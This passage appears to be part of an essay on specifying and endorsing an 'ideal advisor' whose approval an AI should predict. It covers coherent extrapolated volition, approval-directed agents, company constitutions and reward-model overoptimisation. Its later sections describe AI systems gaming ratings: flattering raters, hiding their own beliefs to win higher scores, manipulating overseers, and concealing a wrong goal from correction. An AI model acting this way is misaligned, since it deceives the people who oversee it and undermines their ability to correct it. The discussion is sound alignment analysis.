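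In the two-part design, Rosati's objection applies to endorsement. If the patient is unmoved by what her informed self would advise, the prediction may still be accurate, but she has a reason not to choose that advisor. A developer can check for this reaction before using T by showing people sample verdicts and asking whether they would give them any weight.

Sobel raised the more extreme possibility that the advisor might come to despise people as they are and wish them dead, or go insane from the difficulty of the choices. Gwern dismisses both as anthropomorphic. This is reasonable if the advisor is an abstract judging procedure, but less convincing if she is the patient with more information, because she is then supposed to have human reactions. A person who had experienced a perfect life might well find her old one unbearable.

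The simplest protection is to limit how T changes the patient. The advisor could learn about some things only through descriptions, especially experiences that change whoever has them. Someone who learned about an addictive drug by taking it might end up recommending it. T could also preserve the patient's temperament and main attachments. The drawback is that T would preserve her faults as well, so the tactless woman's advisor would be as tactless as she is.

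### Extrapolating a whole population

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this kind of improvement to everyone at once. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the objective for a future "Friendly AI". According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. It would then look for the desires on which all of humanity converges.

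"Volition" here differs from a decision. In an example from LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Fred wants a diamond and picks box A, but you know that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, and handing him box A would not help him.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, extrapolates a person in three directions: she gains true beliefs, considers more arguments, and knows herself better, with some increase in self-control. Greater self-control raises the question of which parts of a person ought to control the others. The account also acknowledges that even a phrase like "know more" is complicated and value-laden, and it recommends against CEV as the target for a first powerful AI.

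The word "coherent" refers to how people's volitions are combined. The AI acts where nearly everyone's extrapolated wishes agree and leaves other matters alone. For example, it would stop another AI from turning people into paperclips, because almost nobody would want that, but it would not interfere with their choice of pizza toppings. Strength of preference also counts, so a few people who care a great deal can outweigh many who care slightly.

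A bad merging rule can ruin the result even if the AI extrapolates every individual perfectly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "parliament" in which delegates for different views bargain with each other. In the original version, if they fail to agree, a delegate picked at random becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg noticed a danger in this rule, and Yudkowsky added it to the Arbital page in 2023. Suppose that 1% of delegates sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. For the other delegates, a good future is worth 1 and the hell is worth −100. If any of these other delegates would bring about the good future as dictator, the random choice is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to them. They would do better to accept a bargain worth 0, so the 1% can demand almost everything in exchange for doing no harm.

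The objections to ideal advisors seem to carry over to CEV, because working out what humanity would want probably requires working out what each person would want. A person's extrapolated self this year may disagree with next year's. She has the same difficulty comparing lives she hasn't led, and she may look down on the person she was extrapolated from.

One reply is that CEV serves a different purpose from the theories Sobel and Rosati criticized. Those theories try to define what a person's good consists in, so they have to give a plausible answer in every case. CEV is a method for finding out what people value, and a method can be worth using even if it sometimes fails. A commenter on Gwern's post argues that even a theory may leave gaps. Just as a good definition of baldness shouldn't sort every head into bald or not bald, a good account of well-being may be unable to rank some pairs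 of lives.

A version of Bostrom's parliament could also represent a single person. The AI would simulate several versions of her, developing from different starting points and along different paths, and these versions would vote and trade. No member would have to live every life or undergo amnesia, and disagreement between them would be normal. But no member could compare her own life with all the others, some might be insane, and all of them might still look down on the original. If the simulations were detailed enough, they might also be people to whom we have moral obligations.

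The reply is right that a method may have gaps, but a theorist can suspend judgment when it is unclear what the patient's advisor would approve, while an assistant still has to do something. CEV's default of leaving a matter alone works well for pizza toppings, but in the diagnosis case it would mean keeping the secret, which is one of the options in dispute. A description of T that leaves some cases open therefore needs a way to recognise them and an explicit default, such as asking the patient.

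### Ideal selves who disagree

Even careful rules about information and order may leave more than one advisor. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, argues that improving a person's information can multiply her options as well as reduce them. It removes mistaken desires, such as wanting to drink a glass of petrol because she believes it is gin. But it also adds desires she would have had if she had known more, such as a desire for kiwi fruit in someone who has never heard of it. Horne thinks these additions leave a bewildering number of possible lives that would satisfy her about equally well.

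Horne's main example is Greenie, who wants health, friendship and a stimulating life and cares strongly about the environment. From these values, an idealised Greenie could develop into a conservationist or into a violent eco-terrorist who finds her life meaningful and likes her fellow terrorists. Each would be horrified by the other. A single ideal self who could understand both lives might find them equally attractive and have no way to choose, but if no single self could understand both, there are several ideal selves with no common standard.

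Horne's solution is to let the actual person decide which ideal self has authority over her. This seems to defeat the purpose of idealising, which was to escape the actual person's limitations. Horne considers limiting the person's choice through a democratic model and a trusteeship model, but concludes that she is completely free to choose.

This is close to endorsement in the two-part design, except that Greenie chooses after seeing what the idealising process has produced. An assistant could offer the patient a similar choice by telling her that with more time and information she could become firmer about her privacy or come to regret the secret, and describing what might lead to each. Choosing between these predictions would be easier for her than choosing between abstract descriptions, but the assistant could influence her by how it words them. Greenie's case also shows that someone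 else may need to limit the choice, because being well informed didn't make the eco-terrorist harmless.

### A few hours or a very long time

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has contrasted what he would say after a few hours at his desk with what he would say after reflecting for a very long time. The first is a modest idealisation of an advisor, and the second is an ambitious one.

Developers can get direct evidence about the modest kind. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans calls a judgment slow when it takes a long time because the person reasons through many steps, runs experiments or talks to experts. Evans describes an agent that takes the action that would get the highest approval after slow judgment. This agent follows q_T, with T set to a person who has had time to work on the question, and researchers can check its predictions by giving some people that time.

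A few hours of thought will correct haste and simple ignorance, but probably not a mistake that a whole society shares. In an example from Arbital, the ancient Greeks instruct a superintelligence to aim for glorious deaths in battle. A few hours of thought would not have changed many Greek minds about that, but centuries of argument might have. This is the main attraction of the ambitious kind.

However, nobody can collect ratings from such an advisor, and it is unclear what "a very long reflection" means. A person who thought for a thousand years would need a better memory, something to keep her sane and probably some company, and each of these would influence her conclusions. Small differences early on might also lead her to very different conclusions.

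A system could apply Railton's idea of small steps by predicting one short reflection and then another that starts from its result, but errors accumulate. If the system predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils what follows, its chance of predicting 100 steps correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In practice, some errors would cancel out, and procedures that have an overseer check the steps may do better.

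The modest advisor seems the better choice for most purposes, partly because she can recognise her own limits. After a few hours' thought, the patient may still not know whether her daughter has a right to the truth. But she can see that the assistant could tell the daughter next month and could never take the news back, so she may rate silence highest for now. This works less well when waiting is also irreversible, for instance if the patient has only two weeks to live.

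### Four forms of definition

Developers can describe the advisor in ordinary language. This takes little effort, and the same description applies to every case. According to Arbital, an AI needs a question it can compute, and a word like "right" doesn't give it one. Today's language models can respond to a loose description, but the model's interpretation of a phrase like "fully informed" then becomes part of the definition, whether or not the humans share it.

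The most concrete alternative is a real person with more time. The assistant's developers could ask patients for ratings at the time and again after a month, then train the system to predict the later ones. The later ratings would settle many details that nobody thought to write down, but they would also reflect whatever else happened that month, such as a bad reaction to treatment or a quarrel with the daughter.

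Developers can use a panel to average out one person's moods or quirks, but they then have to choose its members, its rules for discussion and how to combine their ratings. Members from the same society may still share its prejudices. Ben-Moshe, building on Adam Smith's idea of an impartial spectator, distinguishes a spectator who applies a society's standards fairly from one who can judge the standards themselves. Among slaveholders, the first kind of spectator might weigh the interests of "all concerned" but count only other slaveholders. Developers should therefore tell the panel whose interests count, including the daughter's in the diagnosis case.

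Finally, developers can write a document that lists values or principles. People can inspect such a document, but it is hard to make complete. The philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, cited on Arbital, has about thirty items and still leaves some out. Somebody also has to apply the document to each case, so the advisor is a reader of the document, and the developers have to describe that reader, including how much she knows and how long she thinks.

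Developers can combine these forms. For the diagnosis, T might be: "The patient has the values she had when she asked for secrecy. She has read her medical notes, heard forty accounts from other families in random order, and thought for a day without severe pain or the assistant's help. She rates what the assistant should do for her as she is now, taking her daughter's interests into account, and gives reasons that her sister could accept." Developers could recruit real patients who nearly fit this description. It would still not specify what to do if the sister and the patient have fallen out.

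## Choosing and endorsing the advisor

Someone still has to endorse the advisor type T, even when it is described in detail. A person can endorse it based on its description, if she reads what the advisor knows and values and approves of letting such a person judge. She can also endorse it based on its verdicts, if she looks at what the advisor would approve in a set of test cases and agrees. People do both when they choose a doctor, looking at the doctor's training and asking friends how their treatment went.

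Someone who has read only the advisor's description can't foresee most of the verdicts it leads to, because working those out is the system's job. If she has seen only verdicts, she doesn't know what produced them and has little idea what to expect next. For example, an advisor who cared only about the hospital's legal costs could agree with her in twenty ordinary cases and then appal her in the next one.

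### When a verdict conflicts with the description

Suppose the patient with the secret diagnosis chooses the impartial panel over her informed self because she knows she is frightened and likes the idea of judges with no stake in her family. The hospital then shows her the panel's ratings for a harder version of her case, in which she has about a year to live and her daughter is about to sign a contract for two years' work abroad. The panel gives 0.75 to telling the daughter at once, 0.60 to urging the patient to tell her, and 0.20 to saying nothing. The patient is horrified that an assistant with access to her messages would reveal her illness against her instructions. She has to give up either this reaction or her endorsement of the panel as described.

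She has good reasons to give up her reaction. She chose the panel because she did not trust her own judgment here, and an advisor who can correct her will sometimes surprise her. If she overrules the panel whenever it disagrees with her, she is following her own present approval. Her reaction may also depend on a mistaken belief. She may think her daughter would rather not know, while the panel has heard from many daughters who found out too late.

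She also has good reasons to give up the panel. When she approved of "people with no stake in the family", she pictured them giving sensible advice and didn't picture them disclosing her medical history. She learns from the verdict what she had approved. People with no stake in the family also lose nothing when its secrets come out, so the feature that attracted her to them may also make them careless. And she has judged particular acts all her life but has hardly ever judged types of advisor, so her reaction to the verdict may be the better guide to what she cares about.

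The hospital can help her by running two checks. First, it can tell her what the panel knows, including the daughters' accounts. If her horror fades, it depended on a missing fact. Second, it can describe the same situation in a stranger's family. If she still objects, fear for her own privacy doesn't explain the objection, and she has a strong case against the panel. If she objects only when the secret is her own, she has more reason to keep the panel and distrust her reaction.

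She could instead amend the description by adding that panel members never approve of passing on an adult's medical information unless someone else's health is at risk. The addition contains no moral terms, so a system could still predict the ratings. Philosophers, following John Rawls, call this mutual adjustment of principles and particular judgments reflective equilibrium. But after twenty amendments, the panel would be little more than a list of her own rules and could do little to correct her. It might also do badly on new cases, even if it fit every case she had seen.

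### Finding the standard a person already has

If a developer asks someone which advisor she endorses, Ridge's theory gives a reason to doubt her answer. Schroeder reports that on Ridge's early account, neither a speaker nor her audience needs to know which ideal observer the speaker approves of. Her approval can follow a standard she couldn't describe, much as a reader can recognise good prose without knowing what makes it good. On a questionnaire about advisor types, she might pick the one that sounds most admirable.

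Schroeder's objection about communication isn't a problem once developers have written T down. But a developer who tried to infer T from people's moral statements could collect a million of them and still not know which advisors the speakers endorse.

If the patient says that the assistant ought to keep quiet, she may endorse her informed self and believe that this self would want silence, or she may endorse the panel and wrongly believe that the panel would want it. To find out which advisor she endorses, the developer has to hold her beliefs fixed by telling her what each advisor recommends in cases where they differ, and then record which recommendation she prefers.

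Suppose the patient prefers the recommendation of the advisor she endorses 80% of the time and the other's 20% of the time. She sides with the panel in seven of ten cases. The probability of her exact sequence of answers is 0.8^7 × 0.2^3 if she endorses the panel and 0.2^7 × 0.8^3 if she endorses her informed self, a ratio of 4^4, or 256. A developer who initially thought the two equally likely would now be more than 99% sure that she endorses the panel.

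The calculation assumes that she endorses one of these two advisors. If her three exceptions are all cases that affect nobody else, she more likely endorses the panel for matters that affect other people and her informed self for the rest. Cases in which the two advisors agree don't change the odds, however many the developer collects.

On Schroeder's account of moral motivation, a new moral belief moves someone to act because it connects with an attitude she already had. This suggests another way to check whether the patient endorses the panel. If she does, learning that it would urge her to be open should pull her at least slightly towards telling her daughter. If she accepts the prediction but feels no pull, she probably doesn't endorse the panel, even if she chose it on the form.

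### How an endorsed advisor can be a mistake

Even if the developer has correctly identified the advisor that the patient endorses, the patient might still wonder whether it is the wrong one. On Blackburn's account, she is worrying that she would change her mind if she improved in some quality she admires, such as information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination or coherence.

The philosopher Andy Egan challenged this explanation by considering what he called stable beliefs, which no such improvement would overturn. If the patient's endorsement would survive every change she would count as an improvement, Blackburn's explanation seems to leave no possible error for her to worry about. Yet she can still think someone else's equally stable endorsement is mistaken, because she needn't share that person's starting point. Expressivism would then guarantee each person who accepts it a protection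 from error that she denies to everyone else. Egan thought this would make expressivists "unpardonably smug", a phrase he took from Blackburn.

Blackburn replied that Egan had confused changes that are improvements with changes that the believer would regard as improvements. Ridge accepts this but thinks it isn't enough, because Blackburn never says exactly what state of mind "I might be mistaken" expresses. On Ridge's own hybrid account, the speaker believes, roughly, that some body of evidence, which she has not ruled out with complete certainty, would permit her by her own standards to give up her confidence in the view.

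This belief is compatible with stability, because stability concerns what *would* happen if she went on learning and reflecting, while the possibility of error concerns what *could* happen. Ridge compares this to dropping a pen. He is extremely confident that it would fall, but he can't be absolutely certain. Similarly, the patient can think that no improvement would turn her against the panel and still admit that some remote discovery could.

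A defender of Egan might then imagine a moral belief that no possible evidence could overturn. Ridge agrees that an expressivist who held such a belief could not admit that she might be wrong, but he blames her rather than the theory, because she would have to give zero probability to every consideration against her view. Ridge is very confident that pleasure is sometimes good as an end, but clever philosophers have argued that nothing is really good, and he thinks it would be arrogant to give their arguments no weight.

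The account assumes that expressivists can explain degrees of confidence in basic moral views, and Ridge acknowledges that this is a substantial assumption. His early ideal-advisor theory explained these degrees of confidence by the relative strength of a person's motives. Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson objected that this has absurd results. Falling in love gives a person a strong new motive, so it would change her confidence in all her basic moral views. A hospital could make a similar mistake if it asked the patient how strongly she felt about the panel and treated her answer as her confidence that the panel was the right choice.

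### A rule for changing the advisor

Ridge is defending a theory of moral thought, but his answer suggests a rule for the design. However many reviews T has survived, the humans should never be certain that it is the right advisor, so they should always keep the ability to replace it. They should also look for criticism from people with different starting points. The same reviewers, returning each year knowing slightly more, will mostly find mistakes they were already close to finding. Daughters who learned the truth late, or patients from places with different ideas of family duty, are more likely to notice a deeper mistake.

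A revision rule also has to specify which standards determine whether a change is an improvement. Ridge distinguishes three possibilities that Egan conflates. A series of changes could count as improving by the standards people hold now, by those they hold at the end, or by those they hold at each step. Using present standards protects people against manipulation but preserves any flaws in those standards. Using final standards would count successful brainwashing as an improvement. Ridge prefers the step-by-step reading for Egan's argument because someone whose belief is stable in this sense has no rational way to abandon it.

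Small changes to T can add up under step-by-step approval, which seems the most natural rule for changing it. Suppose the hospital uses the composite advisor, which favors silence in the original diagnosis case only if the patient's weight w is above two thirds. The hospital starts with w = 0.9 and lowers it by 0.1 at each yearly review, which looks like a modest correction each time. At the third review w reaches 0.6, and the assistant begins urging patients to tell their families. To notice this, reviewers should compare each proposed advisor with both the original and the latest version, and look at every test case whose verdict has changed.

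### The companies' written standards

AI companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. These are the closest existing examples of a written standard chosen for an AI system, although only some passages in them define an advisor.

In January 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its constitution for its Claude models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, describes it as a move away from training the model to follow a simple list. Anthropic chose the content, and the credited authors include "several Claude models" as well as staff. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally favour good judgment over clear rules, but keep a few absolute prohibitions. They note that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, while judgment can adapt to cases that nobody anticipated.

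One of their reasons is that a trait learned in training might spread to other situations. If a developer taught Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the person, Claude might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about people.

This preference affects how people can endorse the document. People can foresee many of a clear rule's verdicts when they approve it, but they can endorse "good judgment" mainly by description. Askell and colleagues come closest to naming an advisor when they explain why Claude should generally put respect for human oversight above its broader ethical principles. They think a good person in Claude's position would do the same. Such a person is an advisor type, but identifying it relies on the moral word "good", which a description of T has to avoid. Most of the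 document gives Claude priorities to weigh and reasons for them. Askell and colleagues hope that Claude will agree with those reasons, whereas the two-part design needs the system only to predict the advisor's ratings.

They expect to revise the document and say that parts of their thinking may later look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong". Ridge recommends this attitude in his answer to Egan.

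OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, presents a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants models to use good judgment where their instructions run out. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A new subsection of the Spec explains how the model should use conversations and memories to understand what people want.

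This arrangement seems to make the actual user the judge, as the model understands her and within limits set by the company. That is closer to present approval than to the approval of an informed or patient advisor. OpenAI said in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that it wanted AI that more people can "help shape". Under the Spec's division of authority, users shape what the model does for them, but the company still chooses the standard.

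Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, the examples are weak evidence for anyone who wants to endorse the Spec on the basis of its verdicts. They resemble the test cases on which the patient's two advisors agree, which leave the odds unchanged.

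Approving of either document also doesn't yet mean approving of the models. OpenAI said its current models don't fully reflect the updated Spec, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). Askell and colleagues give a similar warning about Claude. Someone who endorses a standard should therefore also look at how the system applies it.

### Asking the public

Some procedures let people outside the companies contribute. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. They invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot through Polis, an online platform for finding agreement. Anthropic turned the statements with wide support into a constitution and trained a model on it. This constitution shared about half of its ideas with the company's own. The model showed less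 social bias across nine categories than one trained on the company's constitution, and did about as well on language and mathematics.

The public supplied and ranked the ideas, but Anthropic decided whom to ask, which statements to merge and how to word the result. The final list of principles did not specify an advisor, so applying them depended on the model's judgment.

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, helps a small group write a joint statement on a contested political question. Each member writes an opinion. One language model drafts possible statements, another predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule selects a winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom, participants preferred the machine's statements to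 those of human mediators 56% of the time. That is a modest advantage, though the machine is much easier to run at scale.

A group could use this procedure to write a description of T. However, Tessler's participants chose a position on one question, not an advisor or a list of rules. The system predicted what they would approve of that day, given the information they had.

Wide agreement on a text can also hide differences in how people understand it. Ida and Elis, who use "wrong" by different standards, could both vote for "The AI should never help anyone do wrong" and expect different behaviour from it. Organisers could expose the difference by having participants vote on test cases as well as on principles.

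### Replacing the standard without retraining

Revising T is much easier if the system can follow a new description without new training. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, tested this with lists of principles. The model reads the list with each request, drafts an answer, and rates the draft from 1 to 5 on every principle. If any rating is below 3, it criticises and rewrites the draft. The model's parameters stay fixed, so a developer can replace the standard by replacing the text.

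To make the test demanding, Bell and colleagues included principles the models had not been trained to follow, such as "Avoid anthropocentrism". They ran 500 requests with a list of twelve principles and 500 with a list of ten, and a stronger model judged how often the answers violated a principle. The table compares models that only read the list with models that also checked and revised their drafts.

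| Model | Twelve principles, read only | Twelve, with revision | Ten principles, read only | Ten, with revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.7% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.3% | 13.3% | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 2.9% | 13.8% | 7.7% |

A model can therefore follow a new list to a useful degree, but reading the list may not be enough. With the twelve principles, the whole process used about five times as much text as a single answer. Bell and colleagues avoided this extra text by training a model on the revised answers. Its average score for following the principles rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5, even without the list. The drawback for the two-part design is that the standard would again be in the parameters, where nobody can replace it by editing a document.

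A later method keeps the standard in the text and trains models to apply it. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew their principles from people's statements about what they value in chatbots. They trained five models on 125 of these principles, giving a random eight to fifteen with each request so that no model could succeed by learning one fixed list. They tested the models on 16 principles not used in training. A judge model preferred the trained models' answers to those of the untrained versions, which had read the same principles, in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons.

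The advantage was smaller in unfamiliar fields. In medicine the trained models won 63.0% to 90.5% of comparisons, and in finance 51.5% to 82.4%. Human annotators who checked a sample preferred the trained models' answers 85.3% of the time, compared with 91.3% for the judge, so the judge may be slightly too favourable to the trained models.

The hospital would need more than this. Both experiments replaced lists of principles, not advisors. A reader can often tell from an answer whether it is friendly or mentions other cultures, but not whether the informed patient would approve of it. In addition, Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the trained models have no explicit way to take in an order of priority, and the diagnosis case depends on whether the patient's privacy has priority over her daughter's interest in knowing.

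Earlier training also limits what a new text can do. When Bell and colleagues gave models a list that asked for harmfulness, the models in the earlier experiments became more combative but still did not comply with truly harmful requests. In the later experiments, the models complied with harmful requests less than 1% of the time. These limits help if someone supplies a dangerous standard. But they are also part of the standard the model follows, and people who endorse the text have not endorsed them. The developer should therefore publish the limits it built in as well as the text.

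Being able to swap standards also makes it easier for people to decide which to endorse by looking at their verdicts. A hospital could run the same fifty difficult cases under several draft descriptions and show patients the results that afternoon. Bell and colleagues similarly think that quick revision could bring constitutions closer to reflective equilibrium.

### The system's influence on those who choose

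The system that will follow the standard may also help people choose it by producing the sample verdicts, wording the descriptions and summarising the objections. Claude's constitution lists Claude models among its authors, and Anthropic uses the document to train Claude. A later model's stated agreement with the constitution is therefore weak evidence that the constitution is good. The Habermas Machine selects the drafts it predicts people will rank highest, and a draft could rank highly because it is fair or because it is too vague for anyone to object to.

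An assistant can also influence people gradually, and those who take its advice for ten years may come to endorse advisors who would have given the same advice. If the reviewers judged by their final standards, they would find nothing wrong. But some influence is welcome, since an assistant helps a patient when it changes her mind by telling her something true and relevant.

The most important safeguard is to keep people's endorsement out of the system's training signal. If developers rewarded the system when people endorsed its advisor, training would favour whatever wording won their endorsement. People, not the system, should also select the test cases before any verdicts exist, and include cases on which the candidate advisors disagree.

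The hospital can measure the effect of presentation by varying it at random. Suppose 60% of patients endorse the panel when they read its description first, and 44% when they read it second. If the two groups are the same size, the panel has a 52% majority overall, but the order of the descriptions changes its support by 16 percentage points, far more than its 4-point margin of victory. The hospital should then rewrite the descriptions or give patients more time, and ask again.

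It can also compare people who have used the assistant for a long time with people who haven't. A large difference would be a reason to look at what the assistant had been telling its long-term users, though it wouldn't prove manipulation, because they also know more about what the assistant does.

Letting patients read the system's reasoning might help them understand why it reached a verdict, but Bell and colleagues could not rule out that a model's answer departs from the reasoning it displays. Patients also should not have to review verdicts alone. When the later study asked people which of two answers better followed a set of principles, an annotator matched the majority of the others only 52% to 73% of the time. Each case needs several reviewers, including people who live with the assistant's decisions without using it, as the daughter does.

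## Training a system to predict approval

Once people have endorsed an advisor, developers still need a system that estimates the advisor's approval and acts on the estimate. Christiano described one in 2014 and called it an approval-directed agent. In his example, a system named Arthur has a human overseer named Hugh. Like the system in the two-part design, Arthur estimates a rating for each possible action and takes the action with the highest estimate. The rating, from 0 to 1, is the one Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

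Hugh rates only some actions, and Arthur learns from these ratings to predict how he would rate the rest. Arthur therefore follows q_T, where T is "Hugh, after a few hours' thought".

According to Christiano, such an agent fails gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic one week and hardly looks at the proposals he rates, Arthur will do lazy work, and Hugh will soon notice. If developers had instead given Arthur a slightly wrong goal, Arthur would have a reason to hide the mistake, because Hugh would correct it.

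Christiano also thinks this approach locks in very little. Developers don't have to decide in advance how Arthur should treat tiny probabilities or which theory of rational choice it should use. If such a question comes up, Arthur does what Hugh would rate highest, which can include changing its own reasoning or accepting a better overseer. Hugh's task is also fairly modest. According to Arbital's essay, he needs to know only what Arthur knows to judge an action, though he might have to become radically wiser to judge a whole future.

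The drawback is that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker judge limits the quality of the decisions. If Arthur calculates that a chess sacrifice is best but Hugh would think it is a blunder, Arthur plays a move that Hugh likes instead.

Graceful failure seems most plausible when Hugh's mistakes are lazy or random. But if he oversaw the hospital's assistant and always gave too little weight to patients' children, Arthur would do the same, and the results would look fine to Hugh. Christiano also considered the possibility that developers might accidentally specify the wrong overseer. That overseer might approve of whatever looked reasonable to Hugh, so that Hugh wouldn't discover the mistake. Christiano thought this unlikely, because a failed attempt to specify Hugh probably wouldn't pick out another capable judge.

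### A bridge that might collapse

Suppose Arthur is driving and reaches a bridge. Arthur estimates a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse under the car, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. A safe detour takes a little longer.

If Hugh gives the best action a rating of 1 and everything else 0, Arthur's estimates are:

- drive across: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99
- take the detour: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

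Arthur drives across, risking a fatal crash to save a few minutes. Its predictions are correct. The problem is Hugh's scale, which rates a needless detour no higher than a collapse.

Now suppose Hugh always rates the detour 0.995, because it takes only a little more time. Driving across is still worth 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour. It would do so whenever the chance of collapse was above 0.5%, because Hugh deducts 0.005 for the delay.

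Hugh could also rate the decision by what Arthur knew when making it. He would then give a bad rating to crossing a bridge with a 1% risk of collapse, even if he knew the bridge would hold. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both, which is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and why.

The same problem arises whenever the advisor has information the system lacks, as a "fully informed" advisor almost always does. The informed patient in the diagnosis case knows how her daughter would take the news. Suppose she rates the best action 1 and the others 0. An assistant that assigned a 60% probability to the daughter being better off knowing would tell her, however badly things might go in the other 40% of cases. The description of T therefore has to specify what the ratings measure, and they should reflect how much better one action is than another.

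### Acting on predictions and training for approval

Developers can build Arthur in two ways that may look alike from outside. One is to train a model only to predict Hugh's ratings and have a separate procedure pick the action with the highest predicted rating. Training equally penalizes predictions that are too high or too low, so the model gains nothing by winning Hugh's approval.

The other method is to train Arthur on the ratings themselves, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a later version of Christiano's proposal, Arthur usually acts without review. Occasionally the system instead sends a description of the action to a human operator, who scores it, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Arthur may contain no estimate of anyone's approval. Training strengthens whatever produced the high scores, which could be good judgment or a habit of flattery. Developers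 also can't replace Hugh with another advisor by editing a description of the advisor. The two-part design therefore needs something closer to the prediction method, whether or not a model that predicts approval can itself approve of anything.

Prediction doesn't protect anyone from Hugh's mistakes. If flattery works on Hugh, an accurate model will predict high ratings for flattery, and the procedure will select it. Prediction does remove the pressure to change Hugh. Arbital's essay acknowledges that training on ratings creates an incentive to manipulate them. This incentive applies only to actions that a human reviews, but those actions may be optimised until merely viewing them distorts the human's judgment. Some safety researchers consider this problem fatal.

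A model trained on scores may also learn to give the answer it expects raters to favor instead of the one it believes. Suppose the hospital's assistant believes that the daughter would want to know about the illness, but expects the raters to prefer silence. Recommending silence would earn the higher score, and training would strengthen whatever led the assistant to hold back its own view. The developers would see only the score, so they couldn't tell whether the assistant believed its own answer.

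### Why the highest estimate disappoints

Suppose the assistant considers 100 ways of answering the daughter's questions, and the advisor would rate each of them 0.5. The assistant's estimates are right on average, but each contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the assistant picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 0.75, because it has the largest positive error. This overestimate is called selection error, and it grows with the number of options.

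| Options considered | Average estimate for the winner | True rating of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

So far the assistant has only been too optimistic, because all the options were equally good. But suppose the hospital has also thoroughly tested another option, such as asking the patient again, which has a true rating of 0.6 and an accurate estimate. The assistant would almost certainly pick one of the other 100 options instead because its estimate happened to be too high, even though all 100 are worse.

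If the options really differ in quality, choosing the one with the highest estimate still helps. Suppose the true ratings also vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The winner among 100 then has an estimate of about 0.85 and a true rating of about 0.68. A developer who knows the size of the errors can correct for them by moving each estimate halfway back towards 0.5, which makes the winner's estimate accurate on average.

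The correction is much harder when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose 100 ordinary options have a true rating of 0.5 and typical errors of 0.05, while ten strange ones have a true rating of 0.3 and typical errors of 0.3 because raters have seldom seen anything like them. The highest estimate among the ordinary options will be about 0.63, and at least one strange option will have a higher estimate more than three-quarters of the time. An assistant that picks the option with the highest estimate will therefore do worse on average than one that picks an ordinary option at random.

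### Reward models under pressure

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They couldn't measure what people truly wanted, so they used a fixed reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised answers against those. The fixed model's score at first rose roughly with the square root of the distance from the original model's behaviour, then fell. Researchers call this decline overoptimisation.

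*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, finds the same pattern in reinforcement learning, in training directly on comparisons, and in picking the best of several answers. The pattern can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how the amount of rating data affects the decline. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true quality of possible answers varies with a standard deviation of σ, and developers learn about it from M comparisons. K measures how far the trained system has moved from its original behaviour. They prove that the improvement in true quality can be at most

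σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Choosing the best of N answers corresponds to K = log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.6 for 100 answers. The formula then allows an improvement of at most 2.7σ, if there is enough data. A perfect judge choosing among 100 answers would gain about 2.5σ. With less data, the second term sets the limit, and further optimisation cannot raise it.

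Aouad and colleagues tested this by using a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, then had them pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests. The best true score that each small model reached rose with the square root of the logarithm of M. For the smallest model with error-free comparisons, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The fit was slightly looser when random noise reversed about a third of the comparisons.

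More ratings would help the hospital only slowly, because going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of the logarithm of their number by only about 40%. The hospital would also have to limit how far its assistant searches. The experiment did not use human ratings, which may contain shared biases that more data would not remove.

### Models that mislead their raters

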